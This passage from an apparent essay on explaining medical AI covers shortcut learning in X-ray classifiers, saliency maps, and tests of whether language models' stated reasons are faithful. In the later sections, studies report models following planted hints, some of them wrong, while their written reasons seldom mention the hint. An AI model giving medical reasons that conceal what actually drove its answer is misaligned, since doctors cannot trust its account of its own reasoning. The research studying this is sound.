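Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of not-Q. Let P be the woman's score of 60%. If Q is 30%, the score the model would give a patient with low blood pressure and no fever, the difference is the fever, which adds 30 points. If Q is 20%, the score for a patient with only a fever, the difference is the low blood pressure, which adds 40 points. The Shapley values, 20 points for the fever and 30 for the low blood pressure, don't give the size of either difference, because they average each feature's effect over both orders in which the features can be added to the baseline.

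| Explanation | Question it answers | Does it meet Lipton's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Which parts of the image influenced the output? | Rarely, since it does not show what would differ in an image with another output |
| LIME | How would small changes to this patient alter the output? | Only roughly, and for foils close to this patient |
| Shapley values | How can we divide the gap between this output and a baseline? | Only if the baseline is the foil, and then it shares out joint effects by convention |
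| Counterfactual | What change would have produced another output? | Yes, for that output |
| Minimal sufficient set | Which features guarantee this output? | Partly, since any patient with another output must lack one of them, but it does not say which |
| Interpretable model | How does the model get from features to output? | Yes, for any two patients, if we compare their features |

Even an explanation that meets the condition explains the model's output, not the patient's illness. Suppose an infection caused both the woman's fever and her low blood pressure. If paracetamol brings her temperature back to normal, the model's estimate falls from 60% to 30%, but the infection is still there. The fever's 20 points measure its effect on the estimate, not its role in making her ill. In the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death, an accurate score for asthma would have been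 negative.

### Shortcuts in Covid-19 detectors

A model explanation can still be very useful to someone who suspects that the model is at fault. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what they learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while more than 112,000 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore separate positive from negative X-rays using any systematic difference between the two collections, even one unrelated to the disease.

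The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler networks or a stricter definition of a positive X-ray did not improve performance. The loss suggested that the networks relied on shortcuts, but it did not show which ones.

DeGrave and colleagues therefore made heat maps. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, added arrows, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also trained a program to redraw negative X-rays to look like positive ones. The program made the lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of Covid-19, but it often changed the letters and borders too.

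Neither result proved that the letters mattered to the original networks, so the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of Covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The letters are a good contrastive explanation of the scores because the two versions of each X-ray differed only in the letter. Semmelweis's ward similarly differed mainly in the hand-washing before and after May 1847.

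Testing at a second hospital would not always reveal a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from either hospital's X-rays, so if more men than women have Covid-19 at both, a network could do better than chance at both without detecting the disease. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that doctors had probably used such models rarely or never. His colleague Joseph Janizek added that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when people look at many.

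Newer models seem to have similar weaknesses. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on later X-rays. A model that relies on the drain will do best on patients whose doctors have already found the problem. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, an older network scored 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a more recent model trained on both images and medical reports. The gap was much smaller, 0.84 against 0.81, but the pattern of the model's confidence still suggested that it used the drains. The evidence is weak, because three of the five supposedly drain-free X-rays they checked by eye contained a drain.

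People cannot see some shortcuts even when they know where to look. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes models that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans partly by using signs of sex and race that people could not see. A heat map might highlight the region containing such a sign without anyone recognising the problem.

### Whether a heat map can expose a single mistake

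DeGrave and colleagues could use as many X-rays as they liked to look for a fault in a model, but a doctor usually wants to know whether one prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested heat maps for this purpose in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*. They trained two networks at one American hospital and evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

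The heat maps were not very good at locating abnormalities. At Stanford, a map's brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined in 57.5% of cases for one network and 38.1% for the other. Radiologists who marked a single point were right in 88.8% of cases.

Chapagai and colleagues then measured how strongly each map was concentrated on the chest. If sensible-looking maps accompanied correct predictions, this measure would separate true alarms from false ones. At the original hospital it scored 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, which is close to guessing. The model's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the threshold for reporting an abnormality, scored 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the maps to a warning system based on confidence never raised its score by more than about 0.01.

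For one network, the maps made the warning system worse in Hanoi. At the original hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right, so a rule learned at the original hospital had the relationship backwards at the others. About 57% of this network's alarms in Hanoi were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the alarms reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it only to 50%.

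The measure was crude, because a map can be concentrated on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of it. A radiologist who studied the maps closely might learn more from them, but colour on the lungs alone gives a doctor very little reason to trust a tuberculosis score.

### Approximations and their defenders

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2021 that regulators should not make explainability a strict requirement for medical AI. They criticized explanations from a second program that developers fit to an opaque model's outputs. The second program can produce the same outputs in a different way, so a doctor who reads its explanation may wrongly believe she understands the model. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that an approximate account can mislead people investigating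 a mistake.

They would rather see more clinical trials, and tools that let users check how different inputs would change the model's output. They accept that researchers can use approximations to generate hypotheses for testing. They also think that a model that decides who gets scarce dialysis machines should be interpretable from the start, even if it is less accurate, because patients are owed a fair and open procedure.

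This is a strong criticism of LIME, but it does not apply equally to every post hoc method. Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, which is true if the explanation covers everything the model does. But an incomplete explanation can still be true. "Low blood pressure is enough to raise the alarm" is exactly true of the sepsis model, although it leaves out most of the table. Letting users vary the inputs, as Babic and colleagues suggest, is itself a way to find counterfactuals.

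Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2026) replied in the Hastings Center Report with *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They accept that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that these can still be useful. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that they know to be false. Doctors also rely on colleagues' explanations, which often do not describe how the colleague reached the judgement. In one experiment, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs did. Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding, and think it can help doctors decide how much weight to give an output.

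They also cite an experiment in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate, though other experiments with users have had worse results. They recommend combining post hoc explanations with information about who built the system, what its builders did to avoid bias, and where it is known to fail.

The comparison with idealised models is only partly convincing. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters, but the LIME formula comes with no warning that it will give a negative risk for a healthy patient. Functional understanding is a better defence because we can test it. We could show doctors an explanation, change one of the patient's features, and ask them to predict the model's new output. If they did no better than doctors who had not seen the explanation, the explanation would have failed by its defenders' own standard. Hatherley and colleagues concede that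 post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal shortcuts, so a model could still be unsafe even if its explanations passed this test.

### Sufficient features and critical symptoms

A model can give the right diagnosis for reasons a doctor would not accept. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use minimal sufficient sets to look for such cases. They start with critical symptoms, meaning a combination of findings that is enough for doctors to make the diagnosis. For each patient who has the combination, they check whether every minimal sufficient set for the model's output includes it.

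This test is strict. Suppose the sepsis alarm went off at 15% instead of 25%. Fever alone or low blood pressure alone would then be enough to trigger it. If doctors regarded low blood pressure as the critical symptom, the model would fail the test for the woman who has both, because her fever alone would also trigger the alarm. But a doctor with two good reasons for a diagnosis is not reasoning badly. Sonna and Grastien therefore also suggest a looser test, which requires only that at least one sufficient set include the critical symptoms.

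They applied the strict test to three simple models on public datasets of breast tumours and heart disease. All the models classified every critical case correctly, so accuracy on these cases would not have revealed how much the test results differed between the datasets. The best model on the breast data passed in only about 14% of the critical cases, while the worst on the heart data passed in about 86%.

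However, no doctor chose the critical symptoms. Sonna and Grastien found them by searching the training data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive label. In a few hundred patients, a combination can have no exceptions by chance. Their rule for breast cancer is also odd. It counts cell nuclei with few dents in their outline as a sign of cancer, but irregular nuclei are the usual warning sign, so the labels may have been reversed. The study therefore shows how to make the comparison, but not how often models and doctors disagree.

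### Fitting rival heart diseases to a sound

*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) presents DiagramNet, a system that compares explanations as part of making its diagnosis. DiagramNet classifies recordings of heart sounds as normal or as one of four valve diseases, each of which tends to produce a murmur with a characteristic shape. In aortic stenosis, for example, a stiff valve makes the murmur grow louder and then softer, which doctors draw as a diamond.

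The system first locates the murmur and makes a quick initial diagnosis. It then adjusts the shape for each disease to fit the recording as closely as possible, and measures the remaining error. For disease y, this is the average of

(h_y(t) − a(t))²

over the murmur, where a(t) is the loudness at time t and h_y(t) is the loudness that the fitted shape gives. The system also takes account of whether the murmur comes while the heart is contracting or relaxing, and combines all this with the initial diagnosis.

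In one example, the patient has mitral valve prolapse, but the shape for mitral stenosis also fits the murmur, because it has more adjustable parts and can match the simpler prolapse shape. The timing rules out stenosis, whose murmur occurs while the heart is relaxing, because this murmur occurred while the heart was contracting. This explains why the diagnosis is prolapse rather than stenosis, and the explanation is about the patient's heart as well as the model.

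DiagramNet was right about 96.8% of one-second clips, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary network, so using competing hypotheses need not make a model less accurate. Some of the improvement came from training it to locate the murmur, since even its initial diagnoses were better than the ordinary network's.

Of all these methods, this one comes closest to inference to the best explanation, but it has two limits. The developers wrote the hypotheses by hand, so if a patient had a fifth valve disease, the system would be choosing from a bad lot, in which every hypothesis is wrong. And because the initial diagnosis also influences the final one, the diagram the doctor sees may not have determined the final diagnosis. Six of seven medical students found the diagrams more convincing than heat maps. But the students saw only cases the system had diagnosed correctly, so we don't know whether the diagrams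 would have helped them notice a mistake.

### Checks on an explanation tool

Before buying a tool, a hospital can ask the supplier what baseline each explanation compares the patient with. A Shapley value of 20 points for fever has a different meaning if the baseline is a healthy person than if it is the average patient in intensive care.

Engineers can test a heat map by replacing the model's trained parameters with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which some maps stayed nearly identical. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The maps that Chapagai and colleagues tested did change, but they were still poor at exposing mistakes.

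A more demanding check is to alter whatever the explanation marks as important. If a map highlights a letter on the X-ray, engineers can swap the letter, as DeGrave and colleagues did, and compare the effect with that of swapping random patches. If the score barely changes, the map was probably wrong about the letter. Engineers can also make changes that should not matter, such as altering a few pixels, and see whether the explanation stays the same. It also helps to run a second explanation method, because methods can disagree. For one of Chapagai and colleagues' networks, LIME's results agreed only weakly with those of Grad-CAM and SHAP on how much the model relied on the chest.

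When the hospital tests the model on its own patients, it should also test the explanation tool, including on some patients whom the model got wrong. If the explanations do not identify the model's mistakes better than its confidence does, doctors should not use them as a warning. The hospital can count errors separately for each scanner, and for patients with and without drains. Some faults will not appear in any heat map. At Stanford, one of the networks detected fluid in the lungs in only 0.8% of the patients who had it, compared with 42.4% at the original hospital. It still ranked patients well, so the threshold was probably at fault, and the hospital could reset it using local cases.

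The data need checking as well. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that try to sort X-rays by a single irrelevant property. In one public Covid-19 collection, the programs could separate positive from negative X-rays by sharpness or contrast alone, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Opening some of the files also helps. Pedersen and colleagues found a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

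The doctor can ask, without an engineer's help, whether the explanation would have looked different if the man had pneumonia. A bright patch on the heat map over the shadow in his lung would fit either disease, so it gives her no reason to diagnose tuberculosis rather than pneumonia.

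## Checking the reasons a language model writes

Suppose the doctor gives a language model the man's findings and his chest X-ray. The model answers that he probably has tuberculosis, for three reasons: he has lost ten kilograms; the shadow is near the top of his lung, where tuberculosis often settles; and bacterial pneumonia seldom causes so much weight loss. This answer explains the diagnosis in ordinary medical prose, whereas the tuberculosis score came with no reasons and the heat map could only colour the X-ray. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that physicians can verify such explanations.

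The doctor can ask whether the model's argument is good, meaning that the stated reasons are true and support the diagnosis. She can also ask whether it is faithful, meaning that those reasons produced the answer. A student who copies a neighbour's answer and then writes a correct proof of it has given a good argument but an unfaithful report of how she got the answer.

*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* uses a related distinction, from the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility, which is roughly how convincing people find it. An explanation can be very convincing without being faithful or a good argument.

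### Whether the argument is good

The doctor can check the argument much as she would check a colleague's, by comparing the stated findings with the patient's record and the general claims with the medical literature. She can reject some arguments before making these comparisons. In *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors*, reviewers searched models' answers for statements of the form premise ⇒ conclusion and checked whether each conclusion was consistent with its premise and with known facts. In one example, the premise was that a patient had no breathing tube, and the conclusion was that the patient's only treatment was invasive mechanical ventilation, which requires one.

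Other mistakes are harder to notice without checking a reference. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes a program called FAITH, which scores the claims in a model's answer against a large database of medical facts. Clinicians marked the mistaken statement in each of a set of faulty justifications, and in 83.6% of them it was among the five statements that FAITH scored lowest. Despite its name, FAITH measures agreement with accepted medicine, not faithfulness. Many of GPT-4o's mistakes were about whether some exposure causes a disease. Such mistakes are a serious problem for inference to the best explanation, because a disease explains a finding only if it could have caused it.

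If the model has read an image, the doctor should check that reading first. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues found that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. They suggest that the models misread subtle details at the start and that the later steps compound the mistake. If the shadow is actually at the bottom of the man's lung, the model's second reason is false, however sensible the rest of the argument sounds.

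### Removing a reason

Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore recommends testing faithfulness in a separate experiment that changes the input, instead of scoring it from the output alone. One such experiment is to remove something the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes.

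*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) checked the reasons given by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and had to support each step of their reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

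*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 MedQA questions. Removing a concept that the model had cited changed its answer 23.3% of the time. One question was about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic disorder DiGeorge syndrome. It listed her facial features as a key factor, but removing them did not change its answer, while removing the heart defect did.

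A good argument can also fail this test, so these percentages are less damning than they look. Suppose a doctor suspects tuberculosis because a patient has lost weight, sweats at night, has coughed for two months and has a shadow near the top of one lung. Each finding supports her suspicion, but she would still suspect tuberculosis if any one of them, such as the night sweats, were missing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the stated reasons.

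This may also explain why, in the second study, an average of 21.2% of the cited concepts mattered when the model's answer was right, but 39.8% when it was wrong. The questions that models get right probably contain several clues to the same answer, so losing one makes little difference, while a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after almost any edit. Bolla and colleagues suspect instead that models often reach right answers by a shortcut and add a medical explanation afterwards. The first explanation fits another of the study's results, that the cited concepts mattered more on questions where a model gave varying answers when the researchers repeated the question. A high score on this test is therefore partly a sign that the model's answers are unstable.

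Afolabi and colleagues also report that the removals turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong, and treat this as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. The two rates come from groups of very different sizes, since ChatGPT-5 got only eight of the 100 questions wrong before the removals. Overall, the removals lowered the accuracy of all three models by one to five percentage points.

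A better test also removes findings that the explanation leaves out. Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) measured how much removing each finding changed a model's answers and how often the model's explanations cited that finding. Their faithfulness score is essentially the correlation between the two, so it is 1 if the explanations consistently cite the findings that most affect the answers. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are very uncertain (Claude's plausible range was 0.01 to 0.59), so we cannot conclude that GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was the most faithful.

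One of their questions concerns a nineteen-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other finding, but none of its explanations mentioned it. Almost all mentioned her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much less effect. A doctor could agree with everything in those explanations and still be wrong about what the answer depended on.

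### Planting a hint

The other common test adds something to the question that should not affect the model's answer. Afolabi and colleagues ended each question with a line naming a particular option as correct, and sometimes that option was wrong.

| Model | Chose the wrong option named in the hint | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points |
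| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points |

When the hint was wrong, Claude's explanations mentioned it in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Developers train these models to follow instructions, so it is not very surprising that they followed an explicit hint. Their failure to mention it is more worrying, because the explanations then gave medical reasons for an answer that the hint had usually determined. A subtler cue had little effect. The models did not start to favour option B when it was the right answer in every worked example.

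Many newer models write a long passage of reasoning before their final answer, and this passage is often more informative. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models whose parameters anyone can download 498 mostly non-medical questions with misleading hints added. The hints included a professor's supposed preference for an answer and a supposedly leaked answer key. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) had reported lower rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

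A doctor who reads only the final answer will see fewer of these mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the preliminary reasoning but not in the final answer. They appeared in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest rate in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer in 92.5% of cases.

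These figures are rough. The second study counted keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which could easily appear for other reasons in thousands of words of reasoning. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. It estimates how much a hint changes the answer through the written reasoning, and finds such an effect in several cases where the reasoning never mentions the hint. Suppose the doctor tells the model that she suspects pneumonia, and the model's reasoning then focuses on the fever and omits the weight loss. The reasoning may be faithful in the sense that the fever led to the answer, but her remark determined which findings the model wrote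 about. The paper's argument therefore gives her little reassurance, because she needs to know about the findings that the reasoning left out.

### When unfaithful reasons are good enough

A sound argument supports its conclusion whoever wrote it, so the doctor may use the model's good reasons for tuberculosis even if those reasons didn't produce its answer. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* treats faithfulness as essential in medicine and plausibility as merely important. Requiring faithfulness seems too strong when the doctor can check the argument against her patient's condition.

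The difficulty is that the reasons can all be true and still leave out the evidence against the diagnosis. Suppose tuberculosis and pneumonia start out equally probable. Three findings each favour tuberculosis by 3 to 1, two others each favour pneumonia by 6 to 1, and all five are independent. An explanation that cites only the first three makes the odds of tuberculosis

3 × 3 × 3 = 27,

or about 96%. With all five findings, the odds are

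27 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 3/4,

or about 43%. The doctor could verify each of the three reasons and find nothing wrong, and pneumonia would still be more probable.

A model that produces reasons to fit an answer is likely to leave out findings like the last two, and so is a person defending a diagnosis. In both cases, the remedy is to look at the whole record. The doctor can do this without knowing where the answer came from, but she has to know the record well. An explanation therefore helps her less if she is relying on the model to read a file of several hundred pages.

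Faithfulness matters more when the doctor wants to count the model's agreement as evidence, because agreement that only follows her suggestion adds almost nothing to her own opinion. It also matters to a hospital deciding whether to use the model on future patients, because a good argument about one patient does not show that the model's next answer will be right.

Asking a second model is only a partial check on the first model's reasons. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models chose the same answer 81.2% of the time, but on average shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The models may have found different good evidence, or they may have reached the same answer and filled in the reasons separately. The doctor has to look at both sets of reasons to find out which happened.

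### A fluent account of the wrong disease

Lipton's idea that people use loveliness, the understanding an explanation would give if true, as a guide to likeliness is somewhat harder to apply to explanations from language models. A person who can explain how a disease would produce all of a patient's symptoms usually knows a lot about the disease and has thought about the patient. But a language model can write an explanation with a mechanism, wide scope and a single unifying cause for almost any diagnosis, because its training text is full of such explanations.

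*Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* reports that GPT-4 could set out its reasoning as a differential diagnosis or a Bayesian calculation when asked, but was no more accurate in these formats than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The study suggests that GPT-4 may have reached its diagnosis first and then written it up in the requested format, or that it may already have been doing as well as the case descriptions allowed.

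People without medical training may find it especially hard to tell a good account from one that is only fluent. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

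This is consistent with Lipton's view, because he compared explanations with their rivals. The doctor can ask the model for an equally careful account of how pneumonia would produce the man's findings. Loveliness gives her a reason to prefer tuberculosis only if the pneumonia account is less lovely, for example because it leaves the weight loss as a coincidence.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model while it produces an answer. The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many different concepts. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe a way to separate these concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the numbers at one stage of the computation as a much longer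 list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports interpretable medical features in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one for the specificity of diagnostic tests.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) searched eleven language models for features that correspond to 17 broad groups of disease, such as diseases of the circulation. They used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries that professional coders had already labelled. All eleven models had such features. In the Qwen family, the best single feature for a group separated its summaries from the others with a score of 0.80 to 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5.

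The researchers then tested whether the models use these features. They strengthened the pattern for the correct group while a model was classifying a summary. The probability of the correct answer rose by four to eight percentage points in the five Qwen-family models. It rose by less than two points in the six Gemma models, and for two of those the effect could have been zero. When three of the models wrote their own diagnoses, the same technique produced one or two more correct answers per hundred cases.

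This is evidence that the models represent something medical and that it affects what they write, but it is far from enough to check the reasons for a diagnosis. The groups are too broad to separate asthma from pneumonia, and a discharge summary usually states the diagnosis, so the models did not have to work it out. To check the reasons given for the man with the cough, researchers would need to find features for his weight loss and for tuberculosis, and show that suppressing the weight-loss features weakened the tuberculosis features and changed the answer.

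Vaidyanathan and colleagues also asked a surgeon in training and a medical student to compare pairs of answers. The two raters preferred the answer with more activity in the relevant pattern 56% of the time, which could easily be chance, but 76% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activity. This is promising, but it comes from two people judging one model on one group of diseases, and raters can prefer an answer that is wrong.

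Metzger and colleagues regard these methods as tools that can audit a model but cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe. The labels are uncertain, since one physician might call a feature "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". The work also takes a lot of computing time, because each stage of the model needs its own autoencoder, and training one can take 500 to 3,000 hours on a specialised processor.

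### Scoring the support for a diagnosis

It would help to have a number for how strongly a patient's record supports a diagnosis, whatever reasons a model gives for it. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model-Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried to get one from a second language model. The second model reads the case description and then calculates how predictable the name of the diagnosis is as the next piece of text. If the name consists of n word fragments with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, each given the case and the fragments before it, the score is

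perplexity = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A lower score means the name was less surprising. Among the diagnoses that earlier models had suggested for 392 published cases, the median score was 43.3 for correct ones and 133.3 for incorrect ones. But the two groups overlapped substantially. A randomly chosen correct diagnosis had about a 67% chance of scoring lower than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

Within a single list, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average wrong one about nine times in ten, but not reliably better than the strongest wrong one, which is the comparison a doctor most needs. Hirosawa and colleagues therefore advise against using the score alone to rank diagnoses.

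The formula suggests one reason for the overlap. Suppose two diseases each have a probability of 1%, but the first disease's name is one fragment long and the second's is two. Their perplexities are 100 and 10, so the second disease looks far better supported only because its name is longer. The score also measures which words tend to follow a case description, not directly whether the disease would explain the findings. For now, going through the findings one by one is probably a better measure of support.

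### A short procedure

The doctor should again keep her own suspicion from the model. Once she has its answer, she can check it in five steps:

1. *Verify each cited finding.* She looks at the X-ray to see whether the shadow is near the top of the lung, and weighs the man or finds an earlier weight in his notes.
2. *Look up the causal claims.* The argument for tuberculosis relies on pneumonia seldom causing a loss of ten kilograms, so that claim needs support from a source other than the model.
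3. *Ask for the strongest rival and the evidence against the first diagnosis.* A new conversation is best, so that the model's earlier answer does not influence the reply. For this man the rival might be lung cancer, which would also explain the weight loss.
4. *Look for findings left unexplained.* She makes her own list of the man's findings and crosses off those that tuberculosis would explain. If he also has swollen fingertips, which are more typical of lung cancer, she should find out why before she settles on tuberculosis.
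5. *Ask what would change the answer.* *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes giving facts that support the current answer from identifying a realistic change that would make another answer more appropriate. If the model replies that repeated sputum tests without tuberculosis bacteria would favour cancer, the doctor can check that claim and order the tests.

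## What happens when doctors are shown a model's explanation

Few doctors have time to check every reason a model gives, so we need experiments to find out whether explanations improve their decisions. The most useful ones include some wrong advice and compare doctors who get a model's advice with an explanation to doctors who get the same advice without one.

Researchers can easily forget to include wrong advice when they test explanations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

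Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and doctors who reject wrong advice find the right diagnosis half the time. If they follow 70% of both its right and its wrong advice, they diagnose 59 cases correctly: 56 by following right advice and 3 after rejecting wrong advice. An explanation that merely persuades them to follow 90% of both raises the total to 73 (72 + 1), although they now follow wrong advice in 18 cases instead of 14. If the model were right in only 20 cases, the same explanation would lower the total from 26 to 22.

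### Bare diagnoses, lists and step-by-step reasons

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Philipp Spitzer and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, for a total of 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

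The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis was correct | Radiologists' gain over no model | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
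|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis or a list were more accurate than those who had no model, but these gains could be due to chance.

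Spitzer and colleagues think that the reasons helped radiologists tell good advice from bad. That fits the comparison with the list but not with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists who saw no reasons were just as good at rejecting wrong advice. Faulty reasons also didn't deter radiologists from accepting a correct diagnosis. They followed it 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasons were wrong and 90.8% when the reasons were right. The reasons may simply have made radiologists more willing to accept advice that was usually correct, and GPT-4 was also correct slightly more often when it wrote out its reasons.

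LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, said the study showed that short answers and lists without elaboration can lead to misplaced confidence. The study's figures support this for lists, but not for short answers.

### Why the list did worse

Of the three formats, the list of five looks most like inference to the best explanation, because it ranks rival diagnoses. One reason it did poorly is that GPT-4 ranked them badly. The correct diagnosis came first in 13 of the 20 cases, second in three, and never third, fourth or fifth. In the other four cases it was not on the list, so the radiologists were choosing from a bad lot.

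Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But when the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasons. They note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the model's help made the most difference. When another analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage of reasons over the list fell to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. The case against lists is therefore weaker than the 9.7-point difference suggests.

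Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists so often accepted a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list because five named options look complete, so a doctor stops thinking of others. They cite psychological research on diagrams of possible causes, which suggests that this illusion of completeness grows with the number of options.

Lipton's contrastive questions suggest another explanation. A short justification for each of five diseases doesn't tell the radiologist why the patient has the first rather than the second. She has to make that comparison herself, but the ranking makes it tempting to assume that GPT-4 has already made it. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows a problem with ranked lists but isn't evidence against comparing diagnoses.

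Lists of possible diagnoses can help doctors who would not have thought of the right disease. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists from language models made less experienced physicians significantly better at diagnosing rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. Biased answers from the models greatly reduced the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. This is a reason to doubt that such reasoning generally protects doctors from a model's mistakes.

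### Heat maps of a biased model

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether heat maps protect doctors from a faulty model. Its 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They saw two cases without a model, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heat maps.

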